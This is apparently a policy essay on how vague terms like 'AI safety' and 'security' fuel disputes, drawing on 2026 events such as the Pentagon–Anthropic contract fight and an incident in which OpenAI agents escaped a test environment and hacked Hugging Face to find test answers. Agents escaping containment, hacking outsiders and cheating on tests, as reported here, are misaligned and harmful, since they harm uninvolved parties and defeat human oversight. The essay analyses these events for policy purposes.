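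Loss of control is a harder case. An agent normally has to find and exploit a software flaw to break out of a test environment, so the models most able to escape will often be good hackers, and the threshold may cover them by accident. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are an example. But a high hacking score doesn't show whether a model will use that skill without permission. Two models with the same score would get the same treatment even if one reliably obeyed its operators and the other often ignored them.

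The timing of government access leaves another gap. The government's 30 days come before a developer shares a model with other partners, so they may never begin if the developer uses the model only inside the company. Internal use also carries risk, as when OpenAI's agents got out during an internal evaluation.

The June 2026 order almost entirely leaves out unfair systems. A simple fraud-detection program that wrongly flags far more immigrants than other claimants has a cyber score of zero because it cannot hack anything. Discrimination law and the rules for high-impact AI may still apply to the program, but the order alone gives officials no reason to examine it. Nor does the order give them a reason to examine a companion chatbot that makes lonely teenagers dependent on it.

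A Congressional Research Service briefing identifies gaps in the review, even within cybersecurity. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find a serious problem. A foreign developer that publishes its models for anyone to download seems especially unlikely to give the NSA a month of exclusive access to one. The briefing also warns that an agency holding sensitive details about many models becomes an attractive target for spies.

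In the order's defence, a trigger doesn't have to cover every danger. The NSA has long experience of attacking and defending computers, but no special expertise in hiring discrimination. Officials can measure cyber ability fairly directly, and a developer that learns its model has crossed the threshold knows what kind of harm to guard against. Trump did not present the order as a general policy on AI safety, and it would be a poor one. But officials or companies could come to treat a model below the NSA's threshold as one that the government has checked and found acceptable.

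It is less clear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a Senate bill that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The June order rules out creating a licensing requirement under its section on new models, but that does not stop officials from using other powers or informal pressure.

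### "Artificial" becomes "Super"

Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on websites and in letters, reports and policy papers. Where the rule applies, agencies "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms, according to the order's operative sentence, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

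Trump had proposed the name in a speech at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation.

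The more serious reason in Trump's order is that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop. The order says today's systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, because they also help people do things that were impossible before. The most capable systems can indeed do far more than those of a few years ago, and a reader who took "artificial" to mean "imitation" could underestimate them.

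The new name applies to more than the most capable systems. The order uses the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which dates from January 2021 and is printed in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*. It covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for a given set of human-defined objectives. Such a system takes in information, automatically builds a model from it, and uses the model to produce options.

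That definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers a spam filter as well as OpenAI's most advanced model. It identifies the technology a rule is about but contains no test of danger or fairness, so legislators still need to specify what triggers the rule.

"Superintelligence" also already meant AI far beyond human ability, which most researchers and developers still regarded as hypothetical when Trump signed the order. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes Trump's choice as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. When the linguist Tony Thorne asked ChatGPT which name it would choose, it favoured "AI" because the other name can make a prediction about the future sound like a description of the present (Thorne, 2026, *Intelligence(s) rebranded*). The argument is a good one, although a chatbot's preference is weak evidence.

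Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, Dickey therefore expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. A supplier might answer a federal tender about "SI" using a contract and a safety policy that both refer to "AI". The mismatch is inconvenient but not a legal problem, as long as the two terms have the same definition.

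The federal definition of AI may change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the definition of AI. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the law firm Wiley (2026) lists several laws that could need amending, including the 2021 act that contains the current definition, the CHIPS and Science Act and the provisions behind NIST's work on AI standards. Wiley also warns that federal terms could start to diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

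Little would change if Congress kept the old definition under the new name, Super Intelligence. But if it limited the term to systems with exceptional abilities and used that definition in existing laws, those laws would no longer cover ordinary software, including most of the programs that ethics researchers worry about.

The draft was due on 28 November, and no text appears to have become public by 6 December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the draft to the president, who doesn't have to publish it.

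### Who uses the new name

California immediately rejected the new federal term. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026, *Newsweek*) quotes the order and an objection from Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress from California. Lieu guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, but only for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

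Lieu's exception preserves the older distinction between superintelligence, a level of ability, and AI, the whole field. One member cannot guarantee which terms Congress will use, but Congress writes the statutes, and Trump's order applies only to the executive branch.

Others in Congress wanted to ban superintelligence in the older sense of a system that goes beyond human ability. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) appeared on 23 September, six days before the order. In November, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". In early December, according to Giella, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency and repeated the call for a ban. Because Trump's term also covers systems such as spam filters, which Sanders's ban isn't aimed at, the two men disagree less completely than their words suggest, though they certainly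 disagree about AI.

Federal agencies have mostly complied, but some still use "AI" alongside "Super Intelligence". Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, describes it as the department's flagship work on "Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their titles or descriptions. One is called "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization".

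Some of this may be confusion, but much of it breaks no rule. Researchers presumably named their projects before the change. On 14 October, the Energy Department told staff that they did not need to update published material, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026). The order also sets no deadline for agencies to switch.

The White House took several weeks to change the name on its own AI.gov page. Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks public promises, loaded the page on 2 October and counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the page used only the new name. The White House fact sheet on the order had already used the name retroactively, referring to the Biden administration's "SI policies". Biden's officials never used that phrase, so a search for it in their documents will find nothing.

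Trump has described anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy", and on 27 October he promised to ban the term from relevant documents "and everything else". EconoTimes notes that he gave no date for the ban and did not explain how anyone would enforce it. The September order cannot make newspapers or private companies change their vocabulary. By December he had told reporters that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful.

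### The accord and its auditors

On the day he signed the naming order, Trump also announced voluntary commitments by technology companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reports differ on whether the accord was a separate document. Stanciuc writes that six technology leaders signed the order itself, while Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, describes a separate accord. Compton's version fits better with Trump's later references to the accord by its own name. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the event Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

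On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. The government's definition of AI, the force's subject, includes any software that makes recommendations.

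The Force reintroduced safety. In early December, it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire what Hashim and colleagues call "external safety auditors".

Published accounts of the accord do not define safety. Inside the Suits reported that the White House had not put the accord's text online by the evening of 5 October. Without a shared definition, an auditor would have to rely on the company's own policies or an outside standard.

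The auditors might check only internal controls, an accounting term for procedures that make sure people in an organisation follow its rules. They could then confirm that the right manager approved every release, that staff recorded each failed test and that nobody switched off the monitoring system. Stricter procedures might have helped in several of the incidents of 2026. But a company could pass such an audit while accepting a risk that most people would refuse, because an auditor who checks procedures doesn't have to decide how much risk is tolerable. Somebody would need to say which harms count, and how likely each is allowed to be, before an auditor could call a product safe in the engineers' sense.

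It is also unclear whether safety includes fairness. A company's safety team would test for discrimination if it followed the broad 2023 British definition, but not if it understood safety as control over advanced AI. Nothing made public so far would allow an auditor to determine which interpretation is correct.

Congress might give a firmer answer. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals under consideration in early December, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service lists an older civil rights bill that would also require evaluations of some AI models before deployment. A regulator that can block a model has to decide what "dangerous" means, and the developer could then ask a court whether that decision matched the wording of the law.

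## How loose use of the terms leads to conflict

Officials can disagree for years about what "safety" covers without much harm, as long as nobody has to act on the definition. The disagreement becomes a conflict when someone has to pay for a remedy, give up a responsibility or delay a product. This happened in at least five ways in 2026.

### People agree on a word but expect different actions

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, both companies wanted safer AI. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised tighter containment and monitoring, and invited security teams to apply for access to its models' hacking abilities. In the same announcement, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said AI safety needed "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and that no company could achieve it in secret.

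OpenAI would therefore choose which defenders get its most powerful tools, while Delangue would make such tools available to all defenders. If the companies had defined safety as preventing attacks by AI agents, they would have known they were worried about the same harm, but they would still have disagreed about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Each company's answer also suits its business, since OpenAI sells access to closed models and Hugging Face hosts open ones.

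### A harm falls between two remits

American law may offer no clear way to hold a company responsible when its AI agents hack someone, according to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who intentionally access computers without permission. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack, and a prosecutor cannot charge an AI agent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers, but Hugging Face was a bystander.

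Congress could close this gap by defining an agent's unauthorised access as the act of the company running the agent. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls on policymakers to make companies' liability clear. Hugging Face would then know whom to sue, but it would still be unsettled whether a company that took every reasonable precaution should pay as much as a careless one.

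### Two bodies claim the same harm

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, was already measuring how well AI models can hack when President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in the same subject in June 2026. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations until the new arrangements were in place, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The halt was apparently partial or brief, because CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July.

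An agreed definition could have divided the work, for instance by assigning hacking to the NSA and chemical and biological weapons to CAISI, but it would not have settled whether the results should be public.

### An attack on one meaning discredits the others

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked safety standards with censorship when he renamed the American testing institute in 2025. President Trump went further after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".

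One of Anthropic's objections was that Claude was not reliable enough to run a weapon without a person in control. This was an engineering objection, of the kind an aircraft engineer might raise. If people come to think of such objections as "woke", an officer who asks how often a system picks the wrong target may sound partisan. There is little evidence that this has happened, and Trump's memorandum on national security AI, issued that June, required reliable and controllable systems. A narrower word, such as "reliability", would have made Anthropic's point harder to caricature, but it would not have stopped a president who was determined to attack the company.

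### Two aims look like opposites

In September 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, Trump defended his light approach to regulation by pointing to the race with China (Johnson, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, 2026). His argument holds only if safety rules slow development, as safety measures sometimes do. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that the controls it added after the break-in came "at the cost of research velocity".

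But the break-in also hurt research. OpenAI deactivated one of the models involved, an internal prototype, and restricted its researchers' access to it. Better containment might have prevented both losses. The available surveys, mostly about adoption, don't show that regulation is the main thing holding firms back.

Part of this conflict comes from how "innovation" is defined. If it means new products and discoveries, safety measures can help or hinder it, but if it means freedom from rules, every safety rule reduces it by definition. Agreeing on the first meaning would let the two sides use evidence to judge whether a particular rule helps or hinders innovation. They would still have to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and how dangerous it would be for China to lead.

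### The Hugging Face break-in under five definitions

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on some of its models to test how well they could hack. Hundreds of agents running on these models reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) dates the attack to 11 July and calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems entirely by themselves. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the agents, according to *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* (Lovely).

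Accounts differ on how well OpenAI was watching. The company said its own security team discovered the unusual activity. But people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed it only after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the team found the activity late.

The table shows how officials might treat the break-in if each used only one of the five terms. "Safety" here means keeping AI under human control, as it does for alignment researchers. The third column lists the British body first.

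| Term | What went wrong | Who would lead | What remedy follows | What they might overlook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | Agents chased a test score by means nobody intended, and people lost control of them | AISI; CAISI | Research on alignment and control, stricter tests | Ordinary weaknesses in the companies' networks |
| AI ethics | A company that never agreed to take part bore the risk of someone else's experiment | The data-protection regulator; the FTC | Notice to those affected, compensation, accountable managers | How to prevent the next escape |
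| AI security | An intruder got into private systems | The National Cyber Security Centre; the FBI and the National Cyber Director | Containment, monitoring, repairs | Why the agents attacked without being told to |
| AI innovation | An experiment failed and may lead to stricter rules | The business department; the Commerce Department | Secure places to test, light rules | Costs to outsiders |
| AI adoption | Organisations may lose confidence in agents | The Cabinet Office; the White House budget office | Guidance for people who buy and use agents | The failure happened at the developer, before any customer was involved |

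OpenAI itself used two of these descriptions in August, when it attributed the break-in to a systemic failure of both alignment and security, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*. These failures need separate remedies, because better containment may not stop an agent from trying to cheat, and giving it better aims may still leave a network open to the next agent.

### What Britain did

The British government mostly treated the summer's incidents as a security problem. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that they showed how advances in AI "can create new security challenges if safeguards do not keep pace". He thought comprehensive monitoring and existing good practice, as advised by the National Cyber Security Centre, would almost certainly have prevented them. The centre would continue to develop guidance and standards, while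 AISI would supply evidence and expertise. The government had also committed £115 million from its defence investment plan to two programmes, one for responding to incidents involving agents and one for AI biosecurity.

Narayan mentioned other aims too. He began with economic growth and Britain's need for confidence in the technology, and warned of risks to "public safety and national security". He used the ethics row of the table least, and proposed no compensation or other redress for organisations that agents had attacked.

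Calling the problem "security" also affects who has to act. The main law Narayan cited, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would place duties on critical services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, which are possible victims of attacks. Yet by his own account, the organisations attacked had already met their countries' cyber security standards, and the failures were in the controls on the agents. A safety bill would probably have placed its first duties on developers.

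Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had used the language of safety in a letter to Narayan, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what the break-in meant for Britain's "AI safety framework", what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan's statement of 7 September described no duty to report. By 12 October, the Cabinet Office was also looking at near misses and loss of control, and had the cyber centre and AISI working together on incident response, so the two approaches had moved closer even though no one had agreed on a definition.

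### What the United States did

The first American response was also about security. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring a "cybersecurity incident". On 4 August, Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted to balance responsible use, security and innovation without burdensome rules, according to The CyberWire (2026). He also wanted defenders to adopt AI quickly. His remarks cover four rows of the table, if "responsible use" counts as ethics, but in practice security and innovation received most of the attention.

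The administration was meanwhile building what Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update*, calls an ad-hoc system for reviewing frontier models. The final version contained no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials showed it to companies in early August but did not let them photograph it, so the companies had to work largely from memory. Secrecy makes some sense for a test of hacking ability but is much harder to justify for rules on telling the public about an accident.

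Members of Congress asked broader questions. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing because the models had overcome their controls and OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time. In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape. Their letter, described in Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026), addressed safety and security together. Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that by December House Democrats were signalling new rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

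With a shared definition, OpenAI would have known which agency to call first, and officials would have known which one should lead. The parties would still have disagreed about whether the developer should be legally required to call.

### Who decides whether a model is safe?

The break-in also worsened a quarrel between AI safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME in October, described the quarrel as a clash over how to control powerful AI and "who gets to decide whether it's safe".

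Kapoor and Narayanan describe both sides. Many safety researchers saw a crisis of alignment. They expect future incidents to be more common and more damaging because agents will get better at hiding their reasoning. Cybersecurity specialists mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions and did not think the attack marked a new level of hacking ability.

Some of the bad feeling is about access to politicians. On 16 September, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, briefed senators on AI's dangers together with Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complains that nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response was there. Lee also doubts how firmly people believe in the danger, because they aren't cashing in their retirement accounts. This is a poor test, because someone who puts the chance of extinction within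 a decade at 10%, a figure Hinton has called "not unreasonable", would still most likely need their retirement savings.

Lee's point about missing expertise is stronger. People who investigate break-ins for a living know a lot about how intruders move through a network and how long they stay unnoticed. Aviral Srivastava, a security engineer at Amazon, made a related complaint in TechRound's *Experts Comment* before the break-in. He said the meaning of AI safety keeps expanding while the money goes mainly to alignment research and tests of models' answers. He thought almost nobody was checking the ordinary software that models run on.

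The safety researchers answer that repairing software only prevents a repeat of the last attack. An agent that is trying to get out will look for another way, and a more capable one will find ways its operators haven't considered. Lin and colleagues' distinction by intent does not help much here, because the agents attacked deliberately, in a sense, but no person involved intended the attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position that leans toward cybersecurity. They call the incidents "primarily a security story" and would spend additional money on controlling agents before spending it on aligning them. They argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that more capable agents will require companies to invest in better methods. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

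They are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. A safety researcher could object that we only hear about the agents that get caught. The objection is reasonable but hard to test, since an agent that hides successfully leaves no evidence. More thorough searches of old logs would help. After the break-in, such searches found earlier misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents.

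In this quarrel, people use "safe" to cover both whether a model will try to do something harmful and whether it could succeed if it tried. OpenAI gave these questions to different organisations. It asked CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help establish what the agents had done in the networks, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, to assess the models' behaviour. If governments also separated the questions, neither the security nor the safety community could claim to settle the whole matter, and a minister could see which question was still unanswered.

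Somebody would still have to decide what to do if the answers differed. Suppose the safety testers find that a model often tries to cheat, and the security testers find that it cannot escape. A cautious regulator would hold the model back, while one who trusted the containment would allow its use. A commentary published by CyberScoop argues against "quick-fixes like blocking individual model releases" and for long-term work on national defences. Someone who thinks the risk is greater, and expects a single escape to be catastrophic, would not want to rely on those defences.

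### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August.

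Both sides believed they were using AI responsibly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a memorandum in January with a section called "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", in which he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The memorandum required every contract for AI services to allow any lawful use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

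At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to agree, or he would name it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to provide its services. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found Anthropic to be a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

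The Pentagon had a serious case. Commanders cannot stop mid-operation to discuss a supplier's terms, and voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. The worry about refusals also had some basis, since in 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic resolved the problem, but a refusal in wartime could lead to deaths.

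Anthropic argued that it understood how its models fail. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. The court fight was therefore more about whether the Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing its terms than about whether it had to buy Claude.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic and called the government's reasoning "Orwellian", as the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports. Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ruling a "disgrace" that would disrupt military operations, according to CNN (2026). By August, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin decided mostly for Anthropic that month, finding that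 the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk.

A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

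The two courts were applying different laws with different definitions. The law before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law before the Washington court covers "any person" who might do so or otherwise manipulate it. An American company with an inconvenient contract fits the second definition much more easily. The difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the judges also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's account of its fears.

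On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, also objects that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

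Using "safety" in the engineers' sense might have settled part of the argument over weapons. The two sides could have chosen a military task, agreed on how many errors were tolerable and tested Claude on it. Amodei objected to "today's technology", so a good enough result could have removed his objection.

The same approach would not have worked for surveillance. Anthropic feared that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do, so a use could be lawful and still wrong. Hegseth thought it was enough for a use to be lawful. They could have agreed on every word in the contract and still disagreed about who should set limits where the law does not.

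### Are these really conflicts of interest?

The most common objection to blaming loose terms for conflict is that people fight over money, power and values, and would do so even with perfect definitions. The Pentagon case supports this objection well. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Hegseth understood Anthropic's concerns and still rejected them, so further explanation seems unlikely to have helped.

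Lovely makes a deeper version of the objection. He argues that the companies are racing to build machines that can replace all human labour, and that they have no democratic right to do so without strong public support. A precise government definition of safety would not answer this objection, even if every company met it. TechRound's experts mostly blame incentives. When a company can gain an advantage by releasing a product six weeks earlier, its safety staff are likely to lose the argument whatever their work is called.

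Interests also influence which definition people choose. A developer that wants fewer rules has reason to define innovation as freedom from them, and an agency that wants a larger budget has reason to describe a new danger as part of its remit. If so, people would have to compromise on those interests to agree on definitions, even though the definitions were supposed to make compromise easier.

This objection explains the Pentagon dispute better than it explains the quarrel over Hugging Face. Safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists compete for money and attention, but neither group benefits when agents escape, and both want companies to control the agents better. If they separated "will it try?" from "could it succeed?", they would probably find they agree on much of the first year's work. Nobody seems to have tried this with the people involved, so how much of their quarrel would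 remain is a guess.

The objection also understates the effect of legal definitions. A legislature can impose a definition and a court can enforce it, even if parties with opposed interests don't agree on it. Each side's interests were the same in both cases, but Anthropic won where the statute said "adversary" and lost where it said "any person". Better wording would not have made Hegseth and Amodei agree about surveillance, but it could have limited what Hegseth could do when they disagreed.

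## Proposals for clearer terms, and the case for leaving them broad

Some proposals for clearer terms concern only one distinction. Lin and colleagues would separate safety from security by intent, Yudkowsky wants a separate name for preventing extinction, and Zhao wants a second Chinese word. Others would change how a whole ministry writes its mandates or organises its staff.

### A standard taxonomy

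Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend 18 priorities for AI security, one of which is a standard taxonomy. Most of the team work at RAND, a policy research institute, or Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. They give four examples of ambiguous terms:

- "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from cyber-attacks, or what advanced AI means for national security.
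- "Alignment" can mean alignment with one user or with the values of a whole society.
- "Trustworthiness" can refer to robustness, transparency or various ethical matters.
- "Control" can mean steering AI in general, or particular guardrails for AI with broadly human-like intelligence.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a Wikipedia-style glossary that shows where several definitions coexist, rather than a committee that chooses one meaning for each term. An official drafting a mandate could look up "AI security", see that it has several meanings and write down which one the ministry intends. Gekker and colleagues also suggest workshops, surveys of how people use the terms, and a search for ambiguous terms in existing laws. They would test whether new definitions help people understand.

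The ranking of this proposal came from a small group. The researchers interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. The researchers then stretched the scale, so that a 5 counted as 100, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0 and a 1 as −10. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take. The final score was:

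cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

The taxonomy is ninth on the published list of cost-effective priorities and tenth by raw score. It made the list mostly because it would be cheap, since its average importance was 15.2, compared with 46.9 for the top project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI.

Even that position seems to depend on one person. The published average and spread fit ten ratings: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. The single 5 accounts for 100 of the 152 points. If that person had chosen 4, the cost-effectiveness score would have dropped from 0.51 to about 0.21, well outside the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and that their scale may amplify extreme ratings. Still, on these figures, six of the ten raters gave the idea at least a 4.

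### Vocabularies from standards bodies

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, have published a vocabulary for AI for companies, government agencies and non-profit organisations (ISO/IEC, 2022). A ministry could use it in a contract by stating that technical terms have their ISO meaning.

The *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a joint vocabulary from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council in 2023, takes its definition of "model validation" from a draft of the ISO standard. Validating a model means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A supplier that had to validate a benefits chatbot under this definition could not rely on a high score in a general test.

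NIST, the American standards agency, instead compiled a glossary of 511 terms that allows up to five definitions for each (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*). At least 218 terms have more than one. The glossary was meant to make people aware of the different meanings, which is much of what Gekker and colleagues proposed three years later. In July 2026, NIST still offered a test version as a spreadsheet on its *Glossary* page and promised a final one later.

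Other public bodies do use NIST's definitions. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* takes its definitions from NIST unless it notes otherwise. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also cites NIST in its lexicon. That lexicon lists "alignment" under ethics and governance and "data poisoning" under security, but has no entry for "safety" or "security", two words that caused considerable trouble between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

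### Naming the tool and the harm

In early 2025 a member of a British parliamentary committee asked a panel of experts what AI meant, and got no simple answer. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who also spoke to the committee, describes the exchange in Global Government Forum's *What are we really talking about when we talk about AI?* (2025). She borrows a comparison from Narayanan and Kapoor, who imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, bikes and spacecraft. People would argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, using facts that might be about bikes or planes.

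Officials who buy AI told Parker's institute that they often have to work out for themselves which technology suits their problem. Parker wants people to name the specific tool, its purpose and where it will be used. The British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence has partly done this with a taxonomy that matches problems such as fraud or casework to suitable technologies. Parker thinks the taxonomy still leaves out too much context. The same mathematical technique could be used to decide which projects join the electricity grid first or to match vulnerable people to housing, but these uses raise very different concerns.

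Governments could make the five terms clearer by naming the harm, its cause and the body that has to act. Britain partly did this when it gave its renamed testing institute a list of specific harms. The Center for AI Policy complained that the list left out malfunctions. Any such list has this weakness, because nobody is responsible for a harm that its drafters forgot.

### Working on shared problems

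Hung proposes changing how international discussions are organised rather than changing the terms. He would keep the broad forums but add groups that each work on one subject, such as the fairness of algorithms or privacy rules for training data. Each group would include people from several communities and report to the larger forum. Hung expects the groups to agree more easily on small problems and then build towards a wider framework.

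In a benefits ministry, one such problem might be AI agents that could expose or change claimants' records. A cyber specialist, an alignment researcher, a privacy lawyer and someone who runs the service could work on it together without deciding whether it is a safety or a security problem. They would need a shared budget, and somebody senior would have to choose the problem. Hung acknowledges that too many groups would overstretch attention and resources. Groups looking for easy agreement might also put off the hardest question, how much risk to accept.

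### One promise rewritten twice

At a meeting in April 2024, the United States and the EU promised to work on "advancing safe, secure, and trustworthy AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). This wording is fine for a diplomatic statement, but it would be too vague for the mandate of a benefits ministry's AI unit, because the unit could claim to have fulfilled it by holding a conference.

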